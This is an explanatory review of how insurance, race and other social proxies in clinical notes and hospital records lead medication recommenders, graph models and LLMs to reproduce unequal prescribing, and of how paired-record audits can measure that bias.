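Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical. Sickle cell disease and asthma pointed to Black patients, who have them more often. Other clues were harder to justify. Words for bruised, red or pale skin pointed to White patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Nurses may be missing them on darker skin. Notes on married women in Boston mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In one case, adding a description of a patient's mother as "loving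 and caring" changed a language model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

Models could still predict race after Adam and colleagues deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, and the Boston AUC fell only to 0.73. The study tested race, not poverty, but a model could probably infer Medicaid coverage in much the same way, from mentions of shelters, social workers and missed appointments.

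Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that a doctor supervising such a model probably couldn't tell that it was relying on race. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't show that the model identifies race better than physicians do. The researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two on which it was unsure, so the model also did no better than chance on those ten notes.

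Later research has moved from what models can infer from wording to how wording affects them. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral case descriptions for four conditions, then inserted phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, leaving test results and vital signs unchanged. In one neutral note, a man couldn't take his diuretics consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. In the altered version, he is "noncompliant" and his "trouble" getting there is in quotation marks, which implies that he is to blame.

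Unkind descriptions of patients shifted all nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, toward less intensive care, and a single such sentence was enough to have a measurable effect. These descriptions had a far larger effect than the patient's stated race, sex, age or name. A model can therefore pass a test that changes only the word "Black" and still give worse advice to Black patients if clinicians write about them less kindly.

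The size of that indirect effect is uncertain. In the Columbia notes that Adam and colleagues studied, "demanding" appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients, so the word was rare even though it was more than twice as common for Black patients. Of the four scenarios Huang and colleagues tested, the only one purely about drugs, a choice of painkiller and dose for sickle cell disease, showed the smallest shift. Some of their pairs also differ in content as well as tone. "Frequently overuses oxycodone" is more worrying than sometimes needing more than the prescribed dose, and a careful doctor might respond to it.

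A model may also exaggerate differences in the notes it was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) measured how demographic descriptions changed the words that ClinicalBERT, an older language model trained on MIMIC notes, predicted about patients' behavior and character. The audit attributes most of the bias to amplification by the model rather than to differences already in the notes. It did not test drug recommendations, but it suggests that cleaning up the training notes would not be enough to remove the bias.

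### Unequal prescribing in the past

Proxies do more harm because doctors have prescribed differently to groups of patients with the same need, and not always in the direction one might expect. If doctors had treated these patients alike, inferring who was poor would do little to improve a model's predictions of their prescribing decisions.

Most US evidence shows that minority patients get less medication for acute pain. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* covers 7,367 people with abdominal pain. Compared with White patients, the odds ratio (OR) for receiving an opioid was 0.62 for Black patients, 0.64 for Asian patients and 0.73 for Hispanic patients. An OR of 0.62 would mean that if half of White patients got an opioid, about 38% of comparable Black patients did. Black patients were also less likely to get other painkillers,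 so doctors were not simply replacing opioids with something safer.

In cancer care, the disparities are often in the amount prescribed. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non‐Pharmacologic Pain Management*, Bhattacharyya, Elsaid and colleagues (2026) followed 300,048 older Americans after a cancer diagnosis. Black patients were only 4% less likely than White patients to receive any pain treatment within 90 days, but every minority group started on lower daily opioid doses. Asian and Pacific Islander patients averaged the equivalent of 40.7 milligrams of morphine a day, compared with 46.8 for White patients. *Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain*, a study of the last three months of life, found a similar pattern. South Asian patients received prescriptions at a 7% lower rate than White patients, but 31% less opioid overall. Recommenders that predict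 only drug classes would not capture these differences in amount.

Opioid use can instead be higher in more deprived areas. *Geographical, Socioeconomic, and Gender Inequalities in Opioid Use in Catalonia* (Serra-Pujadas, Alonso-Buxadé and colleagues, 2021) compared pharmacy records across the region's 372 health areas. Women aged 45 to 64 in the most deprived quarter of areas used 124% more weak opioids, such as tramadol and codeine, than women of that age in the least deprived quarter. For strong opioids, the difference was 106% among these women and 60% among men.

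Poorer Catalans did not necessarily get better pain relief, because most of the opioids were for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, for which the benefits are doubtful and addiction is a risk. People in deprived areas may have had more pain, perhaps from heavier work, or less access to alternatives such as physiotherapy. The study adjusted for age and cancer but had no measure of pain. It also compared areas rather than individuals, so it can't show that the poorer residents of an area were the ones taking the drugs.

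US data show both patterns at once. Hu, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021*, calculated how much oxycodone, hydrocodone and morphine reached each community per person and quarter, converted to milligrams of morphine:

| Community | Majority White | Majority non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Least deprived quarter | 82.8 | 46.0 |
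| Most deprived quarter | 134.4 | 78.0 |

Supply rose with deprivation in both columns, but it was more than 40% lower in majority non-White communities at both ends of the deprivation scale. The most deprived of these communities received slightly less than the richest majority White ones. A model trained on such data might recommend more opioids if it picked up on deprivation and fewer if it picked up on race. Researchers who test only for undertreatment of "disadvantaged" patients could miss the bias toward more opioids, or see no bias because the two cancel out in the average.

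Sometimes the disparity is in which drug people get. *A Scoping Review of the Utilization of Opioid Use Treatment, Harm Reduction* describes research on opioid addiction treatment in New York City in 2007. Areas with more poverty and more Black and Hispanic residents had lower rates of buprenorphine treatment and higher rates of methadone treatment. Both drugs work, but US patients usually have to collect methadone at a special clinic, often every day, while they can take buprenorphine at home. A model that learned this pattern would offer poor patients the much more burdensome treatment, and checking only whether everyone got treatment would not reveal the disparity.

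Insurance can affect who gets screened, before anyone considers a drug. *Feasibility of implementing a standardized preeclampsia risk screening tool* looked at 4,556 deliveries after a hospital introduced a questionnaire on the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that low-dose aspirin can help prevent. Clinicians used the tool in 55% of cases. Publicly insured patients made up 48.3% of the unscreened group and 37.9% of the screened group, which implies that clinicians screened about half of publicly insured patients and 60% of everyone else. Spanish speakers were also more likely to go unscreened. If clinicians prescribe aspirin based on the questionnaire, a recommender trained on their prescriptions could learn to recommend it less often for publicly insured women.

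### Judging whether past treatment was fair

A difference in prescribing between groups is not necessarily unfair, because the groups may have had different needs. Perets, Stagno and colleagues reviewed 116 studies in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* and excluded another 45 papers because they reported differences between groups without evidence of bias. To find out whether training data contain label bias, researchers have to estimate what fair treatment would have looked like.

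Comparing overall treatment rates can even get the direction of a disparity wrong. Suppose doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones among rich patients, but only 80% and 40% among poor patients. If 20% of the rich patients and 60% of the poor ones have severe cases, doctors treat 58% of the rich and 64% of the poor. Poor patients are treated more often overall, even though they are 10 percentage points less likely to be treated at each level of severity. The Catalan figures could conceal a disparity like this one, or one in the opposite direction.

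Causal methods try to separate such effects. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* describes an approach that splits a difference in past treatment into a direct part, an indirect part, and a spurious part that arises from shared background causes.

Another method compares patients who would benefit equally from a treatment. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) discusses one version, called principal fairness, which one can write as

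P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A) = P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1))

Here D = 1 means the patient received the treatment, A is the patient's group, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes the patient would have with and without the treatment. The condition holds if patients with the same Y(1) and Y(0) are equally likely to be treated regardless of group. Unlike a comparison of severity alone, it accounts for the fact that a very sick patient may not benefit from the treatment.

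No record contains a patient's outcomes both with and without a treatment, so researchers have to estimate at least one of them. *Causal fairness assessment of treatment allocation with electronic health records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2024) did this for patients with coronary artery disease and sorted them into four groups by their likely response to bypass surgery. In three of the groups, Black patients were 5.4% to 8.7% less likely than others to have the operation. In two, women were 4.4% to 7.7% less likely than men to have it. Researchers could use the same method to assess prescriptions.

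Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without insurance type and a measure of neighborhood deprivation. Social circumstances may still have contributed to the gaps, because these two measures are crude and other items in the record may already have carried the same information.

The method also depends on accurate measurements in the record. Perets and colleagues cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are less reliable for Black patients. If a device makes some patients look healthier than they are, the estimate of how much treatment would help them will be wrong, and unequal treatment may look fair.

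### From unequal decisions to recommendations

Label bias leads to biased recommendations when past decisions were unequal and the input still reveals patients' group membership. Adam and colleagues simulated this combination. They took the notes of all 2,014 adult Black patients in their Boston data and of 2,014 randomly chosen White adults, again without explicit mentions of race. They randomly assigned a made-up condition, such as acute pain, to half of the patients, so that it was equally common in both groups. They also made up the treatment decisions, such as whether to give a painkiller. In one version, 80% of White patients with the condition received the treatment, compared with 70% of Black patients with the condition.

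They trained a simple model on 80% of the patients to predict the treatment from the words in the notes and a field showing whether the patient had the condition. Because they had assigned the condition at random, the notes held no information about who needed treatment. Apart from chance, the words could improve the model's predictions only through their correlation with race.

Among the remaining patients, the model was less likely to recommend treatment for those who were Black. Averaged over 100 runs, a 10-point gap in the training decisions produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. The model reproduced about a third of the bias, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly. The experiment shows that the mechanism works with real notes, but because the decisions were artificial, it doesn't measure how much bias a working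 recommender would have.

A model can amplify the bias it learns. Many recommenders propose a drug when its predicted probability passes a cutoff, which can turn a moderate difference in probability into an all-or-nothing difference in recommendations.

Suppose two groups of patients have the same need for a drug, but clinicians prescribed it to 60% of group A and 42% of group B. A well-trained model that can identify the groups will predict a probability of prescription of 0.60 for everyone in A and 0.42 for everyone in B. If it recommends the drug whenever the probability exceeds 0.50, everyone in A gets the recommendation and nobody in B does, which widens the gap from 18 percentage points to 100.

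Deleting the group from the record can still leave a proxy, such as private insurance, which 80% of group A and 20% of group B have. Suppose the clinicians' decisions depended on the group and not on the insurance itself. Four out of five privately insured patients belong to A, so the predicted probability for privately insured patients is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.564, and the model recommends the drug. For everyone else, it is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.456, and the model does not recommend it.

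| What the model knows besides need | Group A: recommended | Group B: recommended | Gap | Agreement with past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 59% |
| Insurance only | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 55% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 51% |

Deleting the group field reduces the gap to 60 points, still more than three times the gap among the clinicians. Developers might not notice the disparity because recommenders are usually scored on how well they agree with past prescriptions. As the last column shows, that score would rank the most unequal model first and the model that treats everyone alike last.

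A cutoff can also hide a disparity. If clinicians had treated 80% of A and 62% of B, their gap would still be 18 points, but both probabilities would exceed 0.50 and everyone would get the recommendation. Real patients also differ in their test results and other illnesses, so their probabilities vary. Group membership then changes the recommendation only for patients near the cutoff, and the gap in recommendations will usually be smaller than in the earlier example.

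Showing the doctor the probability instead of a yes or no would keep the 18-point difference from growing to 100, but would not remove it. A figure of 42% reflects how often clinicians treated people like the patient, though it looks like a measure of his need. If doctors follow it, their prescriptions may also become training data for the next model.

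## Recommenders trained on hospital records and drug-disease graphs

Most recommenders trained on hospital records convert a patient's diagnoses, procedures and past drugs into numbers, calculate a probability for each drug, and list the drugs whose probability is high enough. During training, a penalty discourages lists that combine drugs that interact harmfully. Few of these systems have an input for income or housing, but social information can still affect their recommendations.

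### From a patient's record to a list of drugs

*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) describes a recent recommender called EviDrug. Suppose a woman with diabetes and heart failure enters the hospital for the third time. For each of her stays, EviDrug calculates 128 numbers from her diagnosis and procedure codes. It then combines the numbers for her two earlier stays, giving more weight to a stay if it was recent or resembles the current one.

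Next, the program calculates a probability for each class of drug. It has one formula for starting a drug and another for continuing it, and the choice depends on whether she received the drug during her last stay. It also looks up similar stays by other patients and checks what their doctors prescribed. It combines the two sources like this:

p = (π + s × ȳ) / (1 + s)

Here π is the probability from her own record, ȳ is the share of similar patients who received the drug (weighted toward the most relevant patients), and s is the weight given to their prescriptions, which ranges from 0 to 4. If π is 0.20, ȳ is 0.50 and s is 2, then p is 0.40. If doctors had given the drug to only 20% of the similar patients, p would be 0.20.

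EviDrug then makes two adjustments. One accounts for which other drugs are likely to be on the list. The other uses a table of how often each code and each drug occurred together in past stays. The program recommends every drug whose final probability is at least 0.30.

A social fact can affect the list through the table. For each code and drug, the table holds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the code's frequency in stays with the drug divided by its frequency in stays without it. Suppose a code for homelessness appeared in 2% of stays with a drug and 6% of stays without it. The ratio is one-third and its logarithm is about −1.1, which lowers the drug's odds of being recommended. The figure would be the same whether doctors avoided the drug because it needs refrigeration or because they assumed homeless patients wouldn't take it. EviDrug's vocabulary for MIMIC has more than 35,000 codes,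 so it probably includes homelessness. The program learns how much weight to give the table, and the adjustment can multiply or divide a drug's odds by at most about 7.4.

### Why training rewards copying

Training adjusts a model until its probabilities fit the prescriptions in the record. Zhao and colleagues use a typical objective for their recommender, RAREMed. It has three parts:

- Match = −Σ [mᵢ log oᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − oᵢ)], over all drugs
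- Rank = Σ max(0, 1 − (oᵢ − oⱼ)) / M, over all pairs in which the doctor prescribed drug i but not drug j
- Interaction = Σ Aᵢⱼ oᵢ oⱼ, over all pairs of drugs

Here mᵢ is 1 if the doctor prescribed drug i and 0 if not, oᵢ is the model's probability for that drug, and M is the number of drugs. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two drugs interact harmfully and 0 otherwise. With the weights that Zhao and colleagues chose, training minimizes

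Loss = 0.3 × (0.97 × Match + 0.03 × Rank) + 0.7 × Interaction

Match and Rank both measure disagreement with the doctor. Suppose a man with a broken leg needed morphine and didn't get it. Match rises by 2.30 if the model gives morphine a probability of 0.9, but by only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model toward the doctor's mistake. If doctors made this mistake more often with poor patients, the result is label bias.

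Only the interaction penalty works against doctors' habits. In MIMIC-IV, 8.1% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed together had a known harmful interaction, compared with 5.1% of the pairs that RAREMed recommended. Developers can therefore train a model to depart from past prescriptions by adding a penalty. But this penalty can't correct unequal treatment, because the table of interactions is the same for every patient. It might even make treatment more unequal, because when two drugs interact, the model can usually reduce its loss most easily by dropping the one with less support in past prescriptions, which may be the one that doctors tended to withhold from poor patients.

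The usual test score, the Jaccard index, has the same weakness as the training objective. It is the number of drugs on both the software's list and the doctor's, divided by the number on at least one of them. RAREMed scored 0.46 on MIMIC-IV, which corresponds to about 8 shared drugs when each list has 12 or 13. The other four or five recommendations count as errors, even if they would have helped the patient. Zhao and colleagues also consider it a good sign when the software recommends about as many drugs as the doctor did. If the doctor prescribed too few, a list with the right number of drugs would look too long.

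Models that use earlier visits can also repeat a patient's own past treatment. COGNet, a recommender from 2022, copies drugs from earlier visits, according to *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model* (2024). When Li and colleagues removed patients' history from EviDrug, its average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the drugs that doctors prescribed, fell from 0.777 to 0.732 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.69 to 0.59 on records from Northwestern's intensive care units. Using past treatment often makes sense, because people with long-term diseases usually stay on their drugs. But if a doctor left out a drug for a bad reason, the model is less likely to recommend it to that patient next time.

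Many of these studies also use data from only part of a hospital stay. *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model* keeps the prescriptions from the first 24 hours and notes that earlier work did the same. This cutoff leaves out most of the prescriptions patients take home.

### Recommenders published in 2026

Newer systems use more information and control drug interactions in new ways, but most still learn from past prescriptions and are scored against them. *HADRec* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a short text listing the patient's diagnoses, procedures and earlier drugs. It also uses each drug's chemical structure and a rule that keeps specific recommendations consistent with broader drug classes. Its recommendations matched doctors' prescriptions more closely than those of eight older methods. However, its training loss has no term for drug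 interactions, and 7.7% of the drug pairs it recommended had a known interaction, compared with 5.9% for SafeDrug, a 2021 system.

During training, EviDrug's penalty for drug interactions rises when more than a target share of the recommended pairs interact and falls when fewer do. In choosing the final version, Li and colleagues accept a reduction in interactions only if average precision falls by no more than 0.002 and the average number of drugs changes by no more than 10%. A correction for social bias would have difficulty passing the same check, because changing many recommendations would reduce agreement with past prescriptions even if patients were better off.

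Another approach leaves the trained model unchanged and controls drug interactions when choosing which drugs to recommend. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (2026) sets a firm limit on interacting pairs and picks the drugs with the highest total score within it. If social information has already lowered a drug's score, the recommendations will reflect that. Chung and colleagues' system searches 461,084 past admissions for similar patients, and their evaluation focuses on drugs that existing prescriptions support. It would be hard for such an evaluation to reveal a treatment that doctors should have used but didn't.

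Judging recommendations by a standard other than past prescriptions is more promising. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) also checks its recommendations against two sets of criteria for older patients, the Beers Criteria and STOPP/START. The Beers Criteria list drugs that are often unsuitable for people aged 65 and over. STOPP/START includes useful drugs that doctors tend to leave out, so it could reveal undertreatment that a comparison with doctors' prescriptions would miss. Researchers would still need to compare the results by insurance or housing to find out whether poor patients are undertreated more often.

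Social information can also be a direct input. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) uses a prompt that begins with the patient's insurance, language, religion, marital status and ethnicity, then lists diagnoses, procedures and earlier drugs, followed by an instruction to predict what to prescribe. The model trains on hospital records. If religion helps predict what doctors ordered, training will strengthen that link, even though religion is rarely a reason to choose one drug over another.

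### Fairness for rare diseases

Zhao and colleagues try to make medication recommendation fairer to patients with rare diseases. Recommenders have few examples of these diseases to learn from, so their recommendations for these patients match doctors' choices less closely. Zhao and colleagues describe this problem as "irrelevant to sensitive attributes", which are characteristics such as race and sex.

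RAREMed aims to improve recommendations for patients with rare diagnoses by training on two tasks before it trains on prescriptions. In one, the model predicts whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belong to the same patient. In the other, it reconstructs the patient's codes from its numerical summary of them. Zhao and colleagues divided patients in MIMIC-IV into five equal groups by how rare their rarest diagnosis was. Adding the two tasks raised the Jaccard index from 0.472 to 0.477 for the group with the most common diagnoses and from 0.441 to 0.452 for the group with the rarest, narrowing the gap from 0.031 to 0.025.

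*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* addresses a related problem, recommending drugs that doctors seldom prescribe. Its method gives an LLM the records of several patients who never received a certain drug. The LLM picks the most plausible candidate for the drug and rewrites that patient's diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit. Training on these invented cases helped improve predictions of rare drugs by up to 30.9% over the strongest competing method. "Counterfactual" in the title refers to the invented cases, not to a test that changes a patient's social circumstances.

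A model can improve recommendations for rare diseases and still recommend worse treatment for poor patients. Comparing the Jaccard index between rich and poor patients can also miss this disparity. If doctors gave morphine to privately insured patients with broken legs but only acetaminophen to those on Medicaid, a model that copied both decisions perfectly would score 1 in each group and appear fair.

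### Audits by insurance, race and language

Very few published studies, if any, have audited drug recommenders trained on hospital records for differences by patients' insurance, race or language. The MIMIC hospital database has columns for all three, so missing data can't be the main reason. Researchers have used some of these columns to audit models for other tasks.

In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three language models to assign diagnosis codes to MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They evaluated the models with F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed codes. One model, GatorTron, scored 62.1 for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 56.2 for those on Medicaid. Its scores varied less by race, from 58.7 for Asian patients to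 61.0 for Black patients.

The size and direction of the insurance gap depended on the measure. When every code counted equally, however common it was, the model scored 46.1 for Medicare patients and 45.1 for Medicaid patients. The AUC was slightly higher for Medicaid patients (0.942) than for Medicare patients (0.936). Age probably explains part of the original gap, since the same model scored 63.4 for patients aged 90 or over and 44.3 for those under 30. An audit of a drug recommender would face the same difficulty, so researchers should choose their measure in advance and compare patients of similar age and health.

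*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) audited a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital. Its AUC differed by up to 0.011 between racial groups and 0.030 between insurance groups. The paper attributes the insurance gap to differences in the complexity of patients' cases rather than to bias in the model.

The closest studies of treatment recommendations examine gender and race. *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (2024) found that a program's pain care recommendations could be biased by gender, depending on which patient information it used. Adam and colleagues tested for racial bias using real nursing notes but simulated treatment decisions. Neither study measures how often a working drug recommender changes its list because of a patient's insurance.

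### Patient characteristics in a drug-disease graph

Some graph models are designed to use patients' demographics. *Demographic Aware Probabilistic Medical Knowledge Graph Embeddings of Electronic Medical Records* (2021) describes DARLING, which uses data from 46,520 MIMIC-III patients. A user enters a disease and the patient's gender, age group and ethnicity. The program calculates how well a drug fits the disease in a different way for each combination of these demographics, so two patients with the same diagnosis but different ethnicities can get different recommendations.

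The most direct study of social determinants in such a graph is *Integrating Social Determinants of Health into Knowledge Graphs* by Shang, He and colleagues (2024). They started with 7,025 MIMIC-III discharge notes already labeled for community, education, economics, environment, and alcohol, tobacco and drug use. They matched each note to the patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, and added phenotypes (observable traits and symptoms) from PrimeKG, a public medical graph. The resulting graph had 7,909 nodes and 1,117,179 edges between them.

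Each social category has its own nodes, such as "Environment: False", which covers homelessness. The meaning of "False" is less clear for some other categories. Education, for example, has no separate label for notes that don't mention it, so "False" may partly reflect what doctors left out rather than how much schooling patients had.

The model is a graph convolutional network, which describes each node with a list of numbers and updates the list using the node's neighbors. One update has the form

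hᵢ(new) = σ(b + Σ hⱼ W / cᵢⱼ), with cᵢⱼ = √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the current list for neighbor j, and the model learns W and b. The function σ can, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. Nodes i and j have nᵢ and nⱼ neighbors, so a neighbor with many links gets less weight. If a drug has 4 links, a disease with 25 links gets a weight of 1/10 and a social node with 2,500 links gets 1/100. Through these updates, a drug linked to "Environment: False" takes on some of that node's numbers, which reflect other drugs that homeless patients received.

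The model scores a drug for a disease by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their two lists and adding the results. Training requires a real drug-disease pair to score at least 1 higher than a random pair.

### The two test graphs and the bias measure

Shang and colleagues wanted the score to be independent of a drug's social links. For each category, they found the drugs that had no link to either of its nodes, and hid one drug-disease edge for each of those drugs. They trained the model on the remaining graph and then made two copies for testing. In one, they linked all these drugs to the "True" node. In the other, they linked them to "False". The trained model scored the hidden pairs in both copies, and the bias was the average size of the difference:

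D = (1/n) × Σ |s₁ − s₀|

Here n is the number of pairs, and s₁ and s₀ are a pair's scores when the drug is linked to "True" and "False", respectively. If the social link had no effect, D would be 0.

To reduce D, they gave each edge between a drug and a social node an adjustable weight eᵢⱼ, so that a neighbor's contribution became eᵢⱼ hⱼ W / cᵢⱼ. They froze the rest of the model and adjusted these weights to minimize the average of (s₁ − s₀)², using different drug-disease pairs from those in the final test.

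| Social category | D before | D after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 158.30 | 20.36 | 87% |
| Economics | 92.40 | 6.91 | 93% |
| Education | 67.95 | 8.83 | 87% |
| Community support absent or lost | 33.16 | 3.15 | 91% |
| Community support present | 5.30 | 1.37 | 74% |

Shang and colleagues also checked whether the model could still rank real drug-disease pairs above random ones. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a real pair 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and averages the results. It was 0.36064 before the adjustment and between 0.36066 and 0.36071 afterward. They conclude that the model became much fairer and kept its "high accuracy". Each real pair was ranked against 20 random ones, so guessing would score about 0.17. A score of 0.361 is clearly better than chance but still modest.

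### What the score differences mean for patients

The study shows that social links can change the scores in a graph model and that reweighting can reduce the change. It doesn't show that a poor patient would get different drugs. The social nodes describe the drugs rather than the patient, so a rich patient and a poor one with the same disease would get the same ranking. The test measures whether the model scores a drug's fit with a disease differently depending on whose records the drug appeared in. This matters when researchers look for new uses for old drugs, the example Shang and colleagues give, because a useful drug might look unpromising if mostly homeless patients had taken it.

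The size of D is also hard to interpret, because the scores have no natural scale. Suppose a drug scores 900 for pneumonia and 700 for bronchitis with one social link, and 1,058 and 858 with the other. D is 158, but the drug still scores 200 points higher for pneumonia. If two drugs score 10.0 and 9.9 for a disease, changing one score by 0.2 could reverse their order. A D of 158 could therefore change fewer recommendations than a D of 0.2. D also leaves out the sign of each difference, so it doesn't show whether a link to hardship raised or lowered the scores.

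Part of D may come from the number of links each node has rather than the social facts. Suppose "Environment: True" has 2,500 links because most notes describe stable housing, and "Environment: False" has 400. For a drug with 4 links, the first node's weight is 1/100 and the second's is 1/40. The two scores could differ even if housed and homeless patients received similar drugs.

The choice of test drugs adds to the uncertainty. A common drug such as furosemide probably has links to both "True" and "False", because patients in both situations took it. Drugs with no link to either, like those tested, are probably rare. The paper's example is an entry for "Pexelizumab/Placebo", apparently from a clinical trial, which doesn't show whether the patient received the drug. The training data contained no links between these drugs and the category, so their scores may change more than those of commonly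 used drugs.

Shang and colleagues take the nearly constant mean reciprocal rank as evidence that their method reduces bias with almost no loss in ranking quality. It could also mean that the social links never mattered much to the ranking, since large changes to their weights hardly affected it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the rankings of the test drugs in the two graphs.

The remedy may amount to ignoring social information. Setting all the adjustable weights to zero would make the scores in the two graphs equal or nearly equal, and nothing in the adjustment rewards the model for keeping a useful social effect. This would do little harm if the links had no legitimate use, but in a system that recommends drugs to individual patients, it could also remove a good reason to avoid a drug that the patient can't store or afford.

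### A stronger test

A stronger study would put patients in the graph and link them to their social facts. Researchers could then run a counterfactual test on each patient by changing only the housing or insurance link. The main result would be the share of patients whose recommended drugs changed, and which drugs they gained or lost. DARLING already accepts a patient's ethnicity in the query, so researchers could run a similar comparison with DARLING without building a new graph.

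They would also need to know how much the lists change for unimportant reasons. They could test this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as an administrative number, and measuring how often the recommendations differ. If 3% of lists change after that and 4% change after a switch from private insurance to Medicaid, there is little evidence of a social effect, but if 15% change after the switch, the difference would need an explanation.

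The study should include drugs that doctors use often and for which the choice matters, such as insulin, blood thinners and painkillers. It should cover discharge prescriptions and include doses, since a patient could get the right drug at too low a dose. Clinicians who don't know which version of the record is which could then judge whether each change helps the patient, harms them or makes no difference. Their judgments would also provide a standard that doesn't depend on past prescriptions.

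## How tests on paired patient records measure leakage

A patient can't be both insured and uninsured at the same visit, so nobody can observe how his doctor would have treated him in other circumstances. But software can process two versions of his record, one insured and one uninsured. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if a model gives different answers to two cases that differ in one detail, that detail caused the difference. This inference holds only if the researcher has ruled out other causes, especially random variation in the model's answers.

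### Choosing cases and changing one detail

To test whether an LLM recommends semaglutide less often to patients on Medicaid, a hospital needs cases in which insurance has no bearing on the medical choice and the choice isn't obvious. If the model recommends the drug to nearly everyone, a social detail is unlikely to change the answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had this problem with one set of cases, where nine of 17 model set-ups offered the comparison patient an opioid at least 95% of the time.

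The number of cases matters more than the number of runs. Young and Matthews also used a set of six cases. If a detail has no effect, the difference in each case is equally likely to go in either direction, which gives 64 possible patterns. In two of these, all six differences go in the same direction, so the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the detail has no effect) is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven patient groups to compare, the strictest threshold was 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so no difference in that set could have met it, however large the difference was or however often they ran the models.

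The clinical facts must be the same in both versions of a record and must not reveal the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models returned that number every time, and the other two returned it in 61% and 83% of responses, so race could hardly affect the rating. They then replaced the score with a description of the patient's behavior, such as pacing the room.

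The hospital can make three versions of each case: one that lists private insurance, one that lists Medicaid, and a control that doesn't mention insurance. If the model recommends semaglutide for 60% of the control cases, 60% of the private ones and 52% of the Medicaid ones, the word "Medicaid" lowered the rate. Without the control, the hospital couldn't tell whether the Medicaid label lowered the rate or the private label raised it.

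Leaving out a line also changes the record's length and form, which may affect the answer. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep the word count the same across versions and add a control with a sham attribute, a label that should make no difference.

### Random variation between runs

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same record can produce different recommendations. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged. With their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They call this rate the instability floor, the baseline for judging how often recommendations change with a patient's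 insurance.

A rate close to the floor doesn't show that the model is fair, though. For a yes-or-no decision on one case, the expected share of pairs that differ is

Share = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the model recommends the drug with private insurance and with Medicaid. The floor for each version is f = 2p(1 − p), the probability that two runs of that version disagree. Suppose p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.40. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49, and the square of the difference between p₀ and p₁ adds only 0.01. The researcher would see 50% of pairs differ instead of 49%, although the model is 10 percentage points less likely to recommend the drug to Medicaid patients.

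Counting the changes in each direction separately shows whether one direction is more common, which the total can't show. In this example, out of 100 pairs, 30 would lose the drug when the insurance changes to Medicaid and 20 would gain it. Random variation alone would produce about equal numbers. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that differ to calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be by chance.

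Researchers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. This eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, though a model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of zero can also distort the result, because a shift in a drug's probability from 51% to 49% could reverse the recommendation every time, while a shift from 95% to 55% would never change it. The test should sample at random if the hospital's system normally does.

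### Measuring a change in one drug

Suppose the hospital runs 200 cases through the model twice, changing only the patient's insurance. The model recommends semaglutide in 120 cases (60%) with private insurance and 104 (52%) with Medicaid. The difference is 8 percentage points, and the odds ratio for Medicaid compared with private insurance is 0.72. The percentage-point difference is easier to interpret, because it means the model recommends the drug for 8 fewer patients in every 100 when their records list Medicaid.

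If the system stops recommending the drug in 26 cases and starts recommending it in 10, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.011. This is fairly good evidence of an effect if the hospital planned to test only this drug and this detail. The test can't determine whether the change is justified.

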